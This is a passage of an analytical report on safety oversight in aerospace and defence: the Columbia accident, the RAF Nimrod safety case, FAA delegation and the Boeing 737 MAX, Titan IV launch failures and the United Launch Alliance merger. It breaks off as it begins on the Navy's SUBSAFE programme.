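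The reorganisations of the previous years affected how engineers handled the strike. Boeing, working for United Space Alliance, estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. Boeing had finished moving responsibility for the model from California to Houston that month, and this was the first mission without direct involvement from the California experts. The Houston engineer had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it here, but didn't consult the California experts. Engineers had validated the model on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was an estimated 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the team discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage from small impacts.

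By 2001, NASA had also stopped requiring Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole shuttle. Boeing analysed each part separately, but foam from the tank hitting the wing is a hazard that begins in one part and damages another. This is probably the clearest link between NASA's retreat from engineering and the accident. It is far from proof that the retreat caused the accident, because the programme already had a formal report on the danger from debris, and managers had not questioned it.

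The formal safety system did not help either. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but said little. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work, and one official in Houston held safety posts for the programme, the space centre and headquarters at the same time. This problem also predated the contract, as GAO had reported in 1990 that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organisation.

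The shuttle budget's loss of about 40 per cent of its purchasing power could instead explain much of this, since NASA would have had to cut its checks even if it had kept all 56 firms. Managers were also under pressure to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004. The board found "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened the shuttle's safety.

More engineers might not have saved Columbia, because NASA's engineers did ask for pictures but lacked the authority to insist. The board's main remedy was therefore an independent technical authority, a body outside the shuttle programme that would set the engineering requirements and decide on any exceptions. The board took the idea partly from the Navy's submarine programme. In the hearing record published as the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), the committee's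 chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, worried that NASA was already advertising changes to its safety organisation that did not address the problems the board had found.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod was an old maritime patrol aircraft that the RAF was using for surveillance. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the British government had asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (October 2009) that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe near one of the tanks. Designers had created the danger gradually, through the original pipe layout in the 1960s, an additional hot-air system in the 1970s and in-flight refuelling equipment in the 1980s.

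The Ministry of Defence had a good opportunity to find the danger before the fire. In the early 2000s it commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, meaning a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was safe enough for a stated use. BAE Systems did most of the work. The company was a product of consolidation. The government had nationalised and merged the main British aircraft makers in 1977, and the resulting firm later combined with Marconi's defence business. BAE held the design knowledge for the Nimrod, so the ministry could hardly have gone elsewhere.

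The ministry's independent adviser was QinetiQ, a company the government had created in 2001 from most of its defence research agency and then begun to sell to private investors. The ministry was therefore paying one contractor to judge another's work, a job its own scientists might once have done.

Haddon-Cave found failures at all three organisations. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". He found that its representatives deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished at a handover meeting in 2004. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's project team left the task to a fairly junior official with too little supervision, and later classed the risk of fire from the hot pipe as tolerable. People in all three organisations assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be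 safe, much as Kraft's committee had assumed that the shuttle was mature.

Haddon-Cave placed much of the blame on cuts and reorganisation at the ministry after a 1998 defence review. The ministry merged the three armed services' support organisations into one and told it to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave's review that officers who wanted promotion had to be on top of airworthiness in the 1990s, but on top of the budget by 2004. Haddon-Cave saw close parallels between the ministry and NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

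The link between a failed check and the accident is much stronger here than in the shuttle's case. The safety case was supposed to find dangers like the hot pipe, and the people who approved it had not examined it properly. The link to the cuts is weaker. Budget pressure may explain why the ministry's officials were distracted, but it does not explain why QinetiQ approved reports it had not read. The dangerous design also dated from decades when the ministry had many more engineers of its own. David Hill, a retired ministry engineer, has argued that the ministry's management of airworthiness began to decline well before 1998.

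Haddon-Cave named ten people at the ministry and the two companies, which made the review unusually severe. The review was not a trial and took evidence in private. In BAE Systems' defence, its written reports listed the unfinished hazards, so a customer who read them carefully would have noticed them. Earlier, in 2008, a coroner had said that the Nimrod had never been airworthy and called for the fleet to stop flying. Ministers refused, arguing that changes since the accident, including an end to refuelling in flight, had made the aircraft safe. After the review, the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised to the families, and the government accepted most of the recommendations.

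The government opened the Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010, the day after the RAF retired the last of its Nimrod patrol aircraft. The authority sets the safety rules for military aircraft and checks that the armed forces and their contractors follow them. Its staff do not answer to the people who fly the aircraft or to those who buy them. But it is still part of the Ministry of Defence, so it depends on the ministry's budget, and it needs the kind of experienced engineers the ministry had spent years letting go.

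## How a regulator comes to depend on the only national producer

Civil regulators also find it hard to keep experienced engineers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on engineers at the companies it oversees. Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design on the regulator's behalf. Their approval replaces a second check by government staff, but they depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion. Boeing has been the only American maker of large airliners since 1997, so much of the knowledge the FAA needs to oversee these aircraft is inside one company.

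### Who approves a new aircraft

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes how the arrangement changed in the 2000s.

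Before then, the FAA appointed each delegated engineer itself, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. One engineer who worked for Boeing under both systems told The Seattle Times that the delegates knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would have.

Under a new system that the FAA created in 2005 and had fully introduced by 2009, the agency authorised the company, which chose the engineers itself. Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of them. Its managers and advisers stood between these engineers and the FAA, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency's specialists. An international team that reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA found that this arrangement discouraged engineers from freely raising concerns with the agency.

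The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Boeing had about 62 delegated engineers for each FAA engineer, and the FAA engineers also had certification work to do. One FAA employee said in an internal survey that meetings with Boeing felt like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons".

The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep the new or safety-critical parts of a design for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

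The new rules covered every manufacturer, so Boeing's position as the only national producer can't explain them. But the review team found that the FAA had also let Boeing accept many of its own certification plans, which set out how a company will prove that a design meets the rules. This did not appear to be common at other companies, though the team had not checked them all. The FAA may have given Boeing more freedom because Boeing was experienced, because it was too big for 24 engineers to supervise closely, or because the agency had grown too deferential.

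The safety record under delegation was also good. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, on more than 10 million flights a year. However, the airlines were mostly flying designs that had been in service for years, so this record showed little about how well the new system would handle a new design. The House committee thinks the good record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

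There had been warnings about relying on Boeing's delegated engineers. In January 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after batteries overheated on two aircraft, and investigators later criticised both the delegated engineers and the FAA for missing flaws in the design. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, and had to promise that the two people in charge of its delegated engineers would not argue the company's side. In February 2017 unions representing FAA engineers said it was contrary to human nature to expect a company with so much money at stake to always judge its own designs correctly.

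### A launch hurried by Airbus

Boeing had not planned to build the 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing small airliner with new engines that would burn up to 15 per cent less fuel. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees that Boeing would probably respond with an entirely new aircraft towards the end of the decade.

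That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, told Boeing's chief executive that American was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing then decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. On 20 July 2011 American announced that it would buy 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing, 100 of them 737s with the new engines. Boeing launched the re-engined 737, called the MAX, in August.

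The haste therefore came from competition, which is evidence against Lina Khan's explanation of Boeing's decline. A second American manufacturer would probably have increased the pressure to hurry.

Competition also affected the details of the MAX's design. Boeing made it a design objective that pilots of the previous 737 could fly the new one without simulator training. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required that training. By early 2017 Southwest had 200 of the aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

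Keeping two aircraft similar can improve safety, because pilots make fewer mistakes in a cockpit they know. But the objective also gave managers a reason to reject anything that looked new. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed speed reading that could be compared with the measured one, as on the 787. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing had also cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing from the programme in 2012. Senior managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the aircraft's milestones.

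### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position. This changed how the aircraft handled in some extreme manoeuvres, in which the FAA requires an airliner to behave smoothly. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

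MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. One faulty sensor could therefore make the software repeatedly push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

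The House committee obtained internal emails and test records showing that people at Boeing knew a lot about these dangers and that little of this knowledge reached the FAA.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes 4 seconds. | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. At least four delegated engineers knew. |
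| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and training. A delegated engineer agreed. | Early briefings presented MCAS as a modification, and FAA engineers did not examine it closely. |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. | FAA test pilots knew of the change, but the office overseeing Boeing and the group responsible for pilot training did not. |
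| June 2016 | After a test flight, a delegated engineer raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed them. | The engineer's concerns never reached the agency. |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It put off the repair until 2020. | A delegated engineer agreed to the delay and did not report it. |

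On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that the software had just become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS. Its employees had repeatedly mentioned the software by name to regulators and airlines, and had called it new. That account is compatible with the committee's evidence, because Boeing could disclose that MCAS existed without explaining what it could do. The international review team concluded that the FAA had received the information in fragments, spread among groups that did not talk to each other. The team thought that FAA specialists with a full description would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' other controls.

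Some of the delegated engineers did their job well. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS activate wrongly, which is what happened in both crashes. But the engineers took their doubts to colleagues at Boeing, who explained them away. No rule required the engineers to tell the FAA, which they were supposed to represent, and it never heard about the flaw from them.

Better reporting might not have been enough. The committee describes two cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, one involving the MAX's rudder cables and the other the 787's lightning protection. In the FAA's survey of its safety staff, 56 per cent of respondents who worked on aircraft certification thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of the staff answered, and 69 per cent of those who did said they were comfortable reporting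 safety concerns.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted second-hand sensor that gave false readings. MCAS kept pushing the nose down until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. A different crew flew the aircraft the next day. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

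Boeing's first safety bulletin after the first crash did not mention MCAS. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

Other people's mistakes, including poor maintenance and the incomplete log, contributed to the Lion Air crash. But mechanics make mistakes on every kind of aircraft, and the software could have detected this one if it had used a second sensor's reading.

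The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. None of them had a national manufacturer to protect by keeping it flying, though Europe had a commercial interest in grounding it. They also had less at stake in the original approval. The FAA had begun its first detailed study of MCAS that January, three months after the first crash. A draft concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules in developing the software and in what it told the agency. If that was correct, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough to prevent the crashes.

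### Pressure on the delegated engineers

In November 2016, while the FAA was finishing its work on the MAX, Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers, and more than 520 took part. The House committee, which received the results from a whistleblower, reports that 39 per cent, about 200 people, had perceived "undue pressure", four-fifths of them more than once. Of all respondents, 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over whether they worked for Boeing or the FAA.

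Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report pressure, but that matters little if many were afraid to report it. However, engineers who felt pressure did not necessarily give in to it, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. If all 1,500 delegated engineers received the survey, only about a third replied.

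In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each delegated engineer individually and forbids managers to interfere with the engineers' work. The law restored part of the arrangement the FAA had given up in the 2000s.

A 2022 survey covered about 1,000 of Boeing's delegated engineers, and 71 per cent responded. Of those who responded, 24 per cent feared retaliation. That is about 170 people, or at least 17 per cent of the whole group. The high response rate makes this survey more reliable than the one in 2016. The fall from 29 per cent in 2016 to 24 per cent in 2022 does not show progress, because the two surveys asked different questions of different groups.

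In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered under the 2020 law reviewed Boeing's safety culture and found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. The panel thought Boeing had made interference with its delegated engineers less likely by reorganising how they were managed. FAA approval protects an engineer's authority to sign, but managers could still punish an engineer through pay or by placing them higher on the list for layoffs.

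### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing through 14,830 feet when a panel blew out of its side. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Everyone survived. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug so others could repair rivets, and then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. They had made no record of opening it, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

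In *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, published in June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board blames Boeing for failing to train and supervise its factory workers adequately. Boeing also had a voluntary safety management system, a company-wide process for finding hazards before they cause harm, but in the two years before the accident it was inadequate and the FAA did not formally oversee it.

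The investigators also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how its workers removed parts and recorded the work. The FAA knew about this kind of problem, whereas with MCAS it didn't know enough about the software.

The design was sound but the workers had not followed it, so the accident had little to do with delegated approval of designs. It has more in common with problems that Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the same factory, reported in June 2018. He wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Workers were exhausted and were doing jobs out of order, and Pierson wanted the line to stop until they caught up. Boeing kept it running, at up to 52 aircraft a month. The House committee found no evidence that these problems contributed to either crash, but jobs done out of order are harder to track,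 which is how the bolts went missing in 2023.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025), the NTSB said Boeing and the FAA had both improved their training and processes since the accident, but still wanted both to get better at identifying manufacturing risks.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged hundreds of quality failures at Renton and at a supplier's factory. It also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated engineer to approve a 737 MAX that the engineer considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. If so, the pressure that engineers reported in 2016 continued after two crashes and a new law.

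### How far Boeing's importance protected it

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, because two Boeing technical pilots had misled the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met the conditions of a deferred prosecution agreement.

Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to compensate airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million, the lowest amount the sentencing guidelines allowed. The Justice Department calculated that Boeing had saved the same amount by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain is a poor deterrent on its own, because a company that expects to escape detection half the time still comes out ahead on average.

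The department had made similar agreements with Toyota in 2014 and General Motors in 2015 after they concealed safety defects, so deferring prosecution was not a special favour to Boeing. But Toyota paid $1.2 billion and General Motors $900 million, and both, unlike Boeing, had to accept an independent monitor.

The door plug blew out two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end. In May 2024 the department decided Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge, rejected the plea deal in December because he objected to the role of diversity in choosing the monitor and to how little say the court would have.

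In May 2025, under a new president, the department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing committed about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million more for the families and $455 million for safety and compliance, and agreed to hire a consultant in place of the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he did not think the agreement served the public interest.

Boeing's importance to the government could explain this leniency. A criminal conviction can lead federal agencies to bar a company from new contracts, and the Air Force relies on Boeing for tankers and fighters. In March 2025, two months before the final agreement, the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47.

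But the timing doesn't prove that military needs influenced the prosecutors. They argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, and in 2022 a jury had acquitted the only person they charged, a former chief technical pilot. The Justice Department had also been ready to see the company convicted in 2024, when the Pentagon depended on it just as heavily.

An older case shows more clearly why an alternative supplier matters. In 2003 the Air Force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two companies were competing for rocket launches. It suspended three Boeing units from new contracts and gave seven of Boeing's launches to Lockheed Martin. The Air Force could punish Boeing this severely because Lockheed Martin could launch the satellites instead.

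Congress has also made an exception for Boeing. A 2020 law required any airliner approved after December 2022 to have a modern system that helps pilots deal with several warnings at once. Two new versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, lacked such a system and were behind schedule. Boeing warned that it might cancel the MAX 10, and Congress lifted the deadline but required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. This is better evidence of special treatment than the criminal case, because Congress changed a safety rule to suit particular aircraft. But Congress had a safety argument as well as an economic one, since a second cockpit layout might have confused pilots who flew several versions of the 737.

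Boeing lost about $36 billion between 2019 and 2024, although the pandemic, a strike and badly priced defence contracts contributed. Groundings, cancelled orders and compensation cost it far more than court penalties did. The criminal penalty of 2021 was less than 1 per cent of the total loss. In the model of a firm's choice of care, even a fine ten times as large would have raised B, the cost of an accident to the firm, by only about 6 per cent.

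Executives also lost their jobs. Boeing dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019. His successor, David Calhoun, announced in March 2024 that he would leave, and the head of the airliner division departed the same day. Kelly Ortberg replaced Calhoun that August.

The FAA also found a way to penalize Boeing without closing the country's only producer of large airliners. After the door plug accident, it capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month until quality improved. Boeing built fewer than that for most of 2024, so the cap probably cost it less than it might seem. But it gave managers a new incentive to improve quality, since they couldn't exceed the cap without first satisfying the regulator. The Air Force had done something similar in 2019, when it twice stopped accepting Boeing's tankers because workers had left debris inside them.

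### Oversight in late 2026

The FAA has been returning responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates to Boeing in stages. Every new aircraft needs one to confirm that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, it let Boeing issue them in alternate weeks. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reports that the FAA restored Boeing's authority for both aircraft in July 2026 after an eight-month review.

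Production is rising too. The FAA raised the cap to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025. According to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*, Boeing has since been testing a rate of 47 and is cautious about going to 52, its rate before the second crash. It has also opened another 737 assembly line. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in November, in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, that the line had passed one regulatory step but that Boeing must complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from it.

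The two delayed versions of the MAX are also close to carrying passengers. The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). In early December Boeing was days away from delivering the first MAX 7 to Southwest, which should begin flying it commercially next spring, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (2026).

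The long wait for both aircraft suggests that the FAA is harder to hurry than it was in 2016. Its decision to let Boeing issue certificates again is weaker evidence that Boeing's quality has improved, because the agency also has a practical reason to hand the work back, since its own inspectors can't easily keep up with 47 aircraft a month. It would be a better sign if delegated engineers no longer feared retaliation.

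## How a few suppliers of rockets and submarines became more careful

The US military buys rockets and submarines for its own use, so it loses a satellite or a crew when one fails, whereas the FAA regulates aircraft that other people buy. The rocket and submarine industries each shrank to one or two suppliers, yet their safety records became very good. They are the best cases against the view that consolidation makes firms complacent, although the rocket makers' record got worse before it got better.

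### Three lost Titans

Lockheed Martin inherited the Titan IV, the military's largest rocket, from Martin Marietta in their 1995 merger. The rocket flew 17 missions without a failure after an explosion in August 1993, then lost three satellites in under nine months. *Assured Access* (Spires, 2021), a history from the Air Force's university press, gives the causes. On 12 August 1998, an electrical short disrupted the guidance computer, and the rocket pitched over about 40 seconds after launch. On 9 April 1999, an upper stage failed to separate because someone had taped a connector incorrectly. Three weeks later, a misplaced decimal point in the software left a communications satellite in the wrong orbit. The three losses cost nearly $3 billion, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999). Boeing's new Delta III also failed twice in the same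 period.

The Air Force asked Larry Welch, a retired general, to lead an inquiry called the Broad Area Review. It counted 12 failures in 200 launches over 12 years, but 5 in the 25 launches of the last ten months. At a steady failure rate of 6 per cent, the chance of five or more failures in 25 launches is about 1.5 per cent. That figure overstates the evidence of a decline, because the reviewers looked at those ten months only because rockets had failed, and new rockets like the Delta III often fail at first. Without the two Delta IIIs, there were three failures in 23 launches, and the chance of at least three is about 16 per cent. But all three involved a single type of rocket with a good recent record, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

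The review blamed mistakes in engineering and factory work, and traced many of them to a "premature 'going out of business' mindset". New rockets were due to replace the Titan, and both the Air Force and its contractors were saving money on it. Lockheed Martin had cut the Titan's quality and engineering staff, and the Air Force's in-house support had fallen by nearly 66 per cent in five years.

Both companies also commissioned their own reviews. Lockheed Martin (1999) published the findings of a team led by Tom Young, a former president of Martin Marietta. The team criticised weak accountability, poor management of suppliers and the loss of experienced people. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the team found the division was skimping on quality controls to cut costs. The same division had failed six consecutive tests of a missile interceptor, so its trouble went beyond one ageing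 rocket. Boeing (1999) reported that its reviewers wanted more attention to quality at every stage, and expected this to lower costs as well.

The mergers may well have contributed, since both firms had recently gone through one and Lockheed Martin, at least, was cutting too deeply. But a rocket program near retirement tends to lose good staff under any owner, and the Air Force was cutting its own engineers at the same time. A second check usually catches mistakes like the wrongly taped connector and the decimal point error, but not a shared belief like NASA's that foam was harmless.

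### When cost came first

In 2002 Young led another panel, for the Pentagon, which examined satellites as well as rockets. Its report, *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (Defense Science Board and Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, 2003), concluded that cost had "replaced mission success as the primary driver" of how officials managed space programmes. The panel listed consolidation among the changes of the 1990s but not among its five reasons for the resulting delays and overruns, and it put much of the blame on the government, as the customer.

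The Air Force had given contractors responsibility for whole systems and had replaced "oversight" with "insight", as NASA did with the shuttle. In 1992 its space acquisition centre had 1,428 authorised posts for officers in engineering and management. By 2003 it had 856, and the number of lieutenants, the most junior officers, had risen from 76 to 315. Programme managers stayed for about two years on average, too short to see most satellites from design to launch. Some government and contractor staff knew about problems but did not report them because they believed their superiors did not want to hear about them.

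The panel also found that competition could do harm. In recent contests for space contracts, the incumbent had lost more than 90 per cent of the time, because newcomers did not know the true costs and could promise more. For one missile-warning satellite system, the contractor bid $1.6 billion, while officials put the most probable cost at $2.4 billion. The estimated cost roughly tripled after the award, partly because officials kept adding requirements. The programme's plan for testing software was also far too optimistic.

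A company that wins a contract by underbidding has to save money somewhere, and tests are easy to cut. Losing a rival could therefore make a supplier more careful, provided the customer then pays a realistic price. The panel advised the government to hold competitions only when they were clearly in its interest. This advice suited established contractors, and Young had run one, but the bidding record supports it.

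### Paying for a second opinion

Welch's review recommended that the Air Force reverse the cuts in engineering support and send more technical staff to factories and launch bases. It also called for a single Air Force centre to certify that each rocket and satellite was ready, and for a thorough analysis after every flight. This work is part of mission assurance, which consists of the reviews, tests and independent analyses meant to make sure a launch succeeds.

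The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit founded in 1960 to give the government technical advice, did much of the independent analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how it worked. The corporation's engineers joined a project when officials were setting the requirements. They reviewed the design, the software, the hardware and how the satellite fitted the rocket, and could run tests in their own laboratories. Before launch, the corporation sent the Air Force a formal letter stating that it had independently verified that the rocket was ready. Afterwards, its engineers studied the flight data for lessons. The corporation employed about 2,200 technical staff and was not responsible for the launch schedule or the cost.

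The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches with this kind of review, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. A government satellite cost about $1 billion and took about five years to build, so a gap that large would be worth:

(0.146 − 0.029) × $1 billion = $117 million per launch

The real benefit is probably smaller, because companies were flying more new and untried rockets than the military was, and the Aerospace Corporation had not prevented the three Titan losses. But even if its reviews accounted for only a quarter of the gap, they would be worth about $29 million a launch.

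When a launch fails, the company loses some fees and reputation, but the government loses the satellite. In the model of a firm's choice of care, B, the firm's own loss from an accident, therefore excludes most of the harm. The government can correct this by paying for tests, which lowers k, the cost of care, or by paying extra for success, which raises B.

The Pentagon had planned to buy flights on two new rockets, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V, at fixed prices and with little say in how the companies worked. After a review, it added engineering support and checks, which were the main reason the programme's cost had risen 13 per cent by late 2002. From 2006 it paid the companies' costs directly, with bonuses for successful missions.

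From 2000 until their retirement, the older rockets flew 109 times without a failure: 68 Delta IIs, 26 Atlas IIs and 15 Titans. At the earlier failure rate of 6 per cent, the chance of 109 straight successes would have been about 1 in 850. The 41 Atlas II and Titan launches all took place by the end of 2005, when Boeing and Lockheed Martin were still separate launch companies.

This comes close to a case in which only one thing changed. The same merged firms built the same rockets before and after 1999, but their customer watched them far more closely afterwards. The companies had also frightened themselves, and their own reforms must deserve some of the credit. The Air Force did not fully rebuild its staff either. Its acquisition centre still had 40 per cent fewer of these posts in 2003 than in 1992. The money and the outside analysts may have mattered more than the number of officers. The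 U.S. Air Force's *Report shows space programs improving* quotes a later review in which Young said that "mission success is back as the primary focus", though he was judging the response to his own advice.

### One company with two rockets

The Atlas V and Delta IV both first flew in 2002, just as the commercial launches that were supposed to support them disappeared. In May 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed combining their rocket businesses in a joint company, United Launch Alliance, which would be the only supplier of large rockets to the US government.

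Moiseyev (2006), a senior merger official at the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to the Pentagon that the deal would probably be illegal unless other public benefits outweighed the harm. He warned that monopolies "almost always lead to higher prices, lower quality and inferior service". The companies expected to save about $150 million a year, but he doubted they would pass on much of the savings. The two firms were already due to receive nearly $550 million a year in government support for their factories and launch sites.

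In its reply, the Department of Defense (2006) agreed that prices would probably rise in the long term and that the savings were too small to justify the loss of competition. It still supported the merger because it expected launches to become more reliable. Launch teams keep their skills by launching rockets, and a combined team would get more practice. The department calculated that each company was flying so rarely that its likely failure rate was "statistically unacceptable".

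The Pentagon also gave an example of how keeping the companies separate could hinder safety. When Boeing's Delta IV had a battery problem, Lockheed Martin's batteries solved it, but the two companies spent more than two months on the contract.

The argument about practice is reasonable, but the evidence for it was weaker than the letter suggests. The Pentagon had found that two older rockets failed less often in periods when they flew more. But reliability could also have led to more flights, because a failure grounds a rocket for months, and a design whose faults have been corrected attracts more customers.

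In October 2006 the Federal Trade Commission approved the merger by five votes to none. Its conditions protected rival makers of satellites and rockets but did not replace the lost competition between the two owners. Kovacic (2007), writing for three commissioners in *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, said that regulators should normally insist on at least two suppliers for every weapon. He made an exception here because dividing a small number of launches between two firms would deny each "the experience it needs to remain proficient".

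Some backup survived the merger because national policy required the company to keep both rockets in production, so that a failure of one would not stop all launches. The Pentagon estimated that recovering from a failure took seven months on average and sometimes nearly two years. But both rockets used versions of the same upper-stage engine, so a fault in that engine could have grounded both.

The merger also brought risks. GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2008) describes the attempt to unite "two distinct corporate cultures" while reducing five sites to two. The two rockets had flown 21 successful missions by then, but no single version had flown seven times, the number engineers consider enough to show that a production process is reliable. Officials also told GAO they lacked the staff for the closer oversight the Pentagon now wanted.

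The company's eventual launch record was remarkable. Roll Call's *National Security Space Launch Mission Demands Precision* (2014), an admiring article, counts 81 successful launches in a row. If each launch had carried a 6 per cent risk of failure, the chance of such a run would have been under 1 per cent. The count is slightly generous because it includes a 2007 launch in which an Atlas V's upper stage shut down early and left its satellites in a lower orbit than planned, although the customer called the mission a success.

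The customer's engineers stayed closely involved. The Atlas V's main engine came from a factory outside Moscow. According to Spires, a team from the company, the Air Force and the Aerospace Corporation visited two or three times a year, reviewed every change to the design or manufacturing process, and inspected the engines before shipment. The team assumed that their hosts were listening, so they passed notes to discuss anything in private.

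All this was expensive. RAND's *New Family of Space-Launch Vehicles Likely to Meet National Security Needs* (2006) had warned that the government would probably be the rockets' only user and would have to pay for everything. By 2014 United Launch Alliance was receiving about $1 billion a year to maintain its launch sites and technical skills. Its new rival, SpaceX, offered a launch for $54 million and put the price of a comparable Atlas V launch at $150 million to $180 million. Paying an extra $100 million to launch a $1 billion satellite is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of failure by about ten percentage points.

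### SUBSAFE

The US Navy learned much earlier to check its suppliers. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and let in seawater, causing the reactor to shut down, and that the crew then could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

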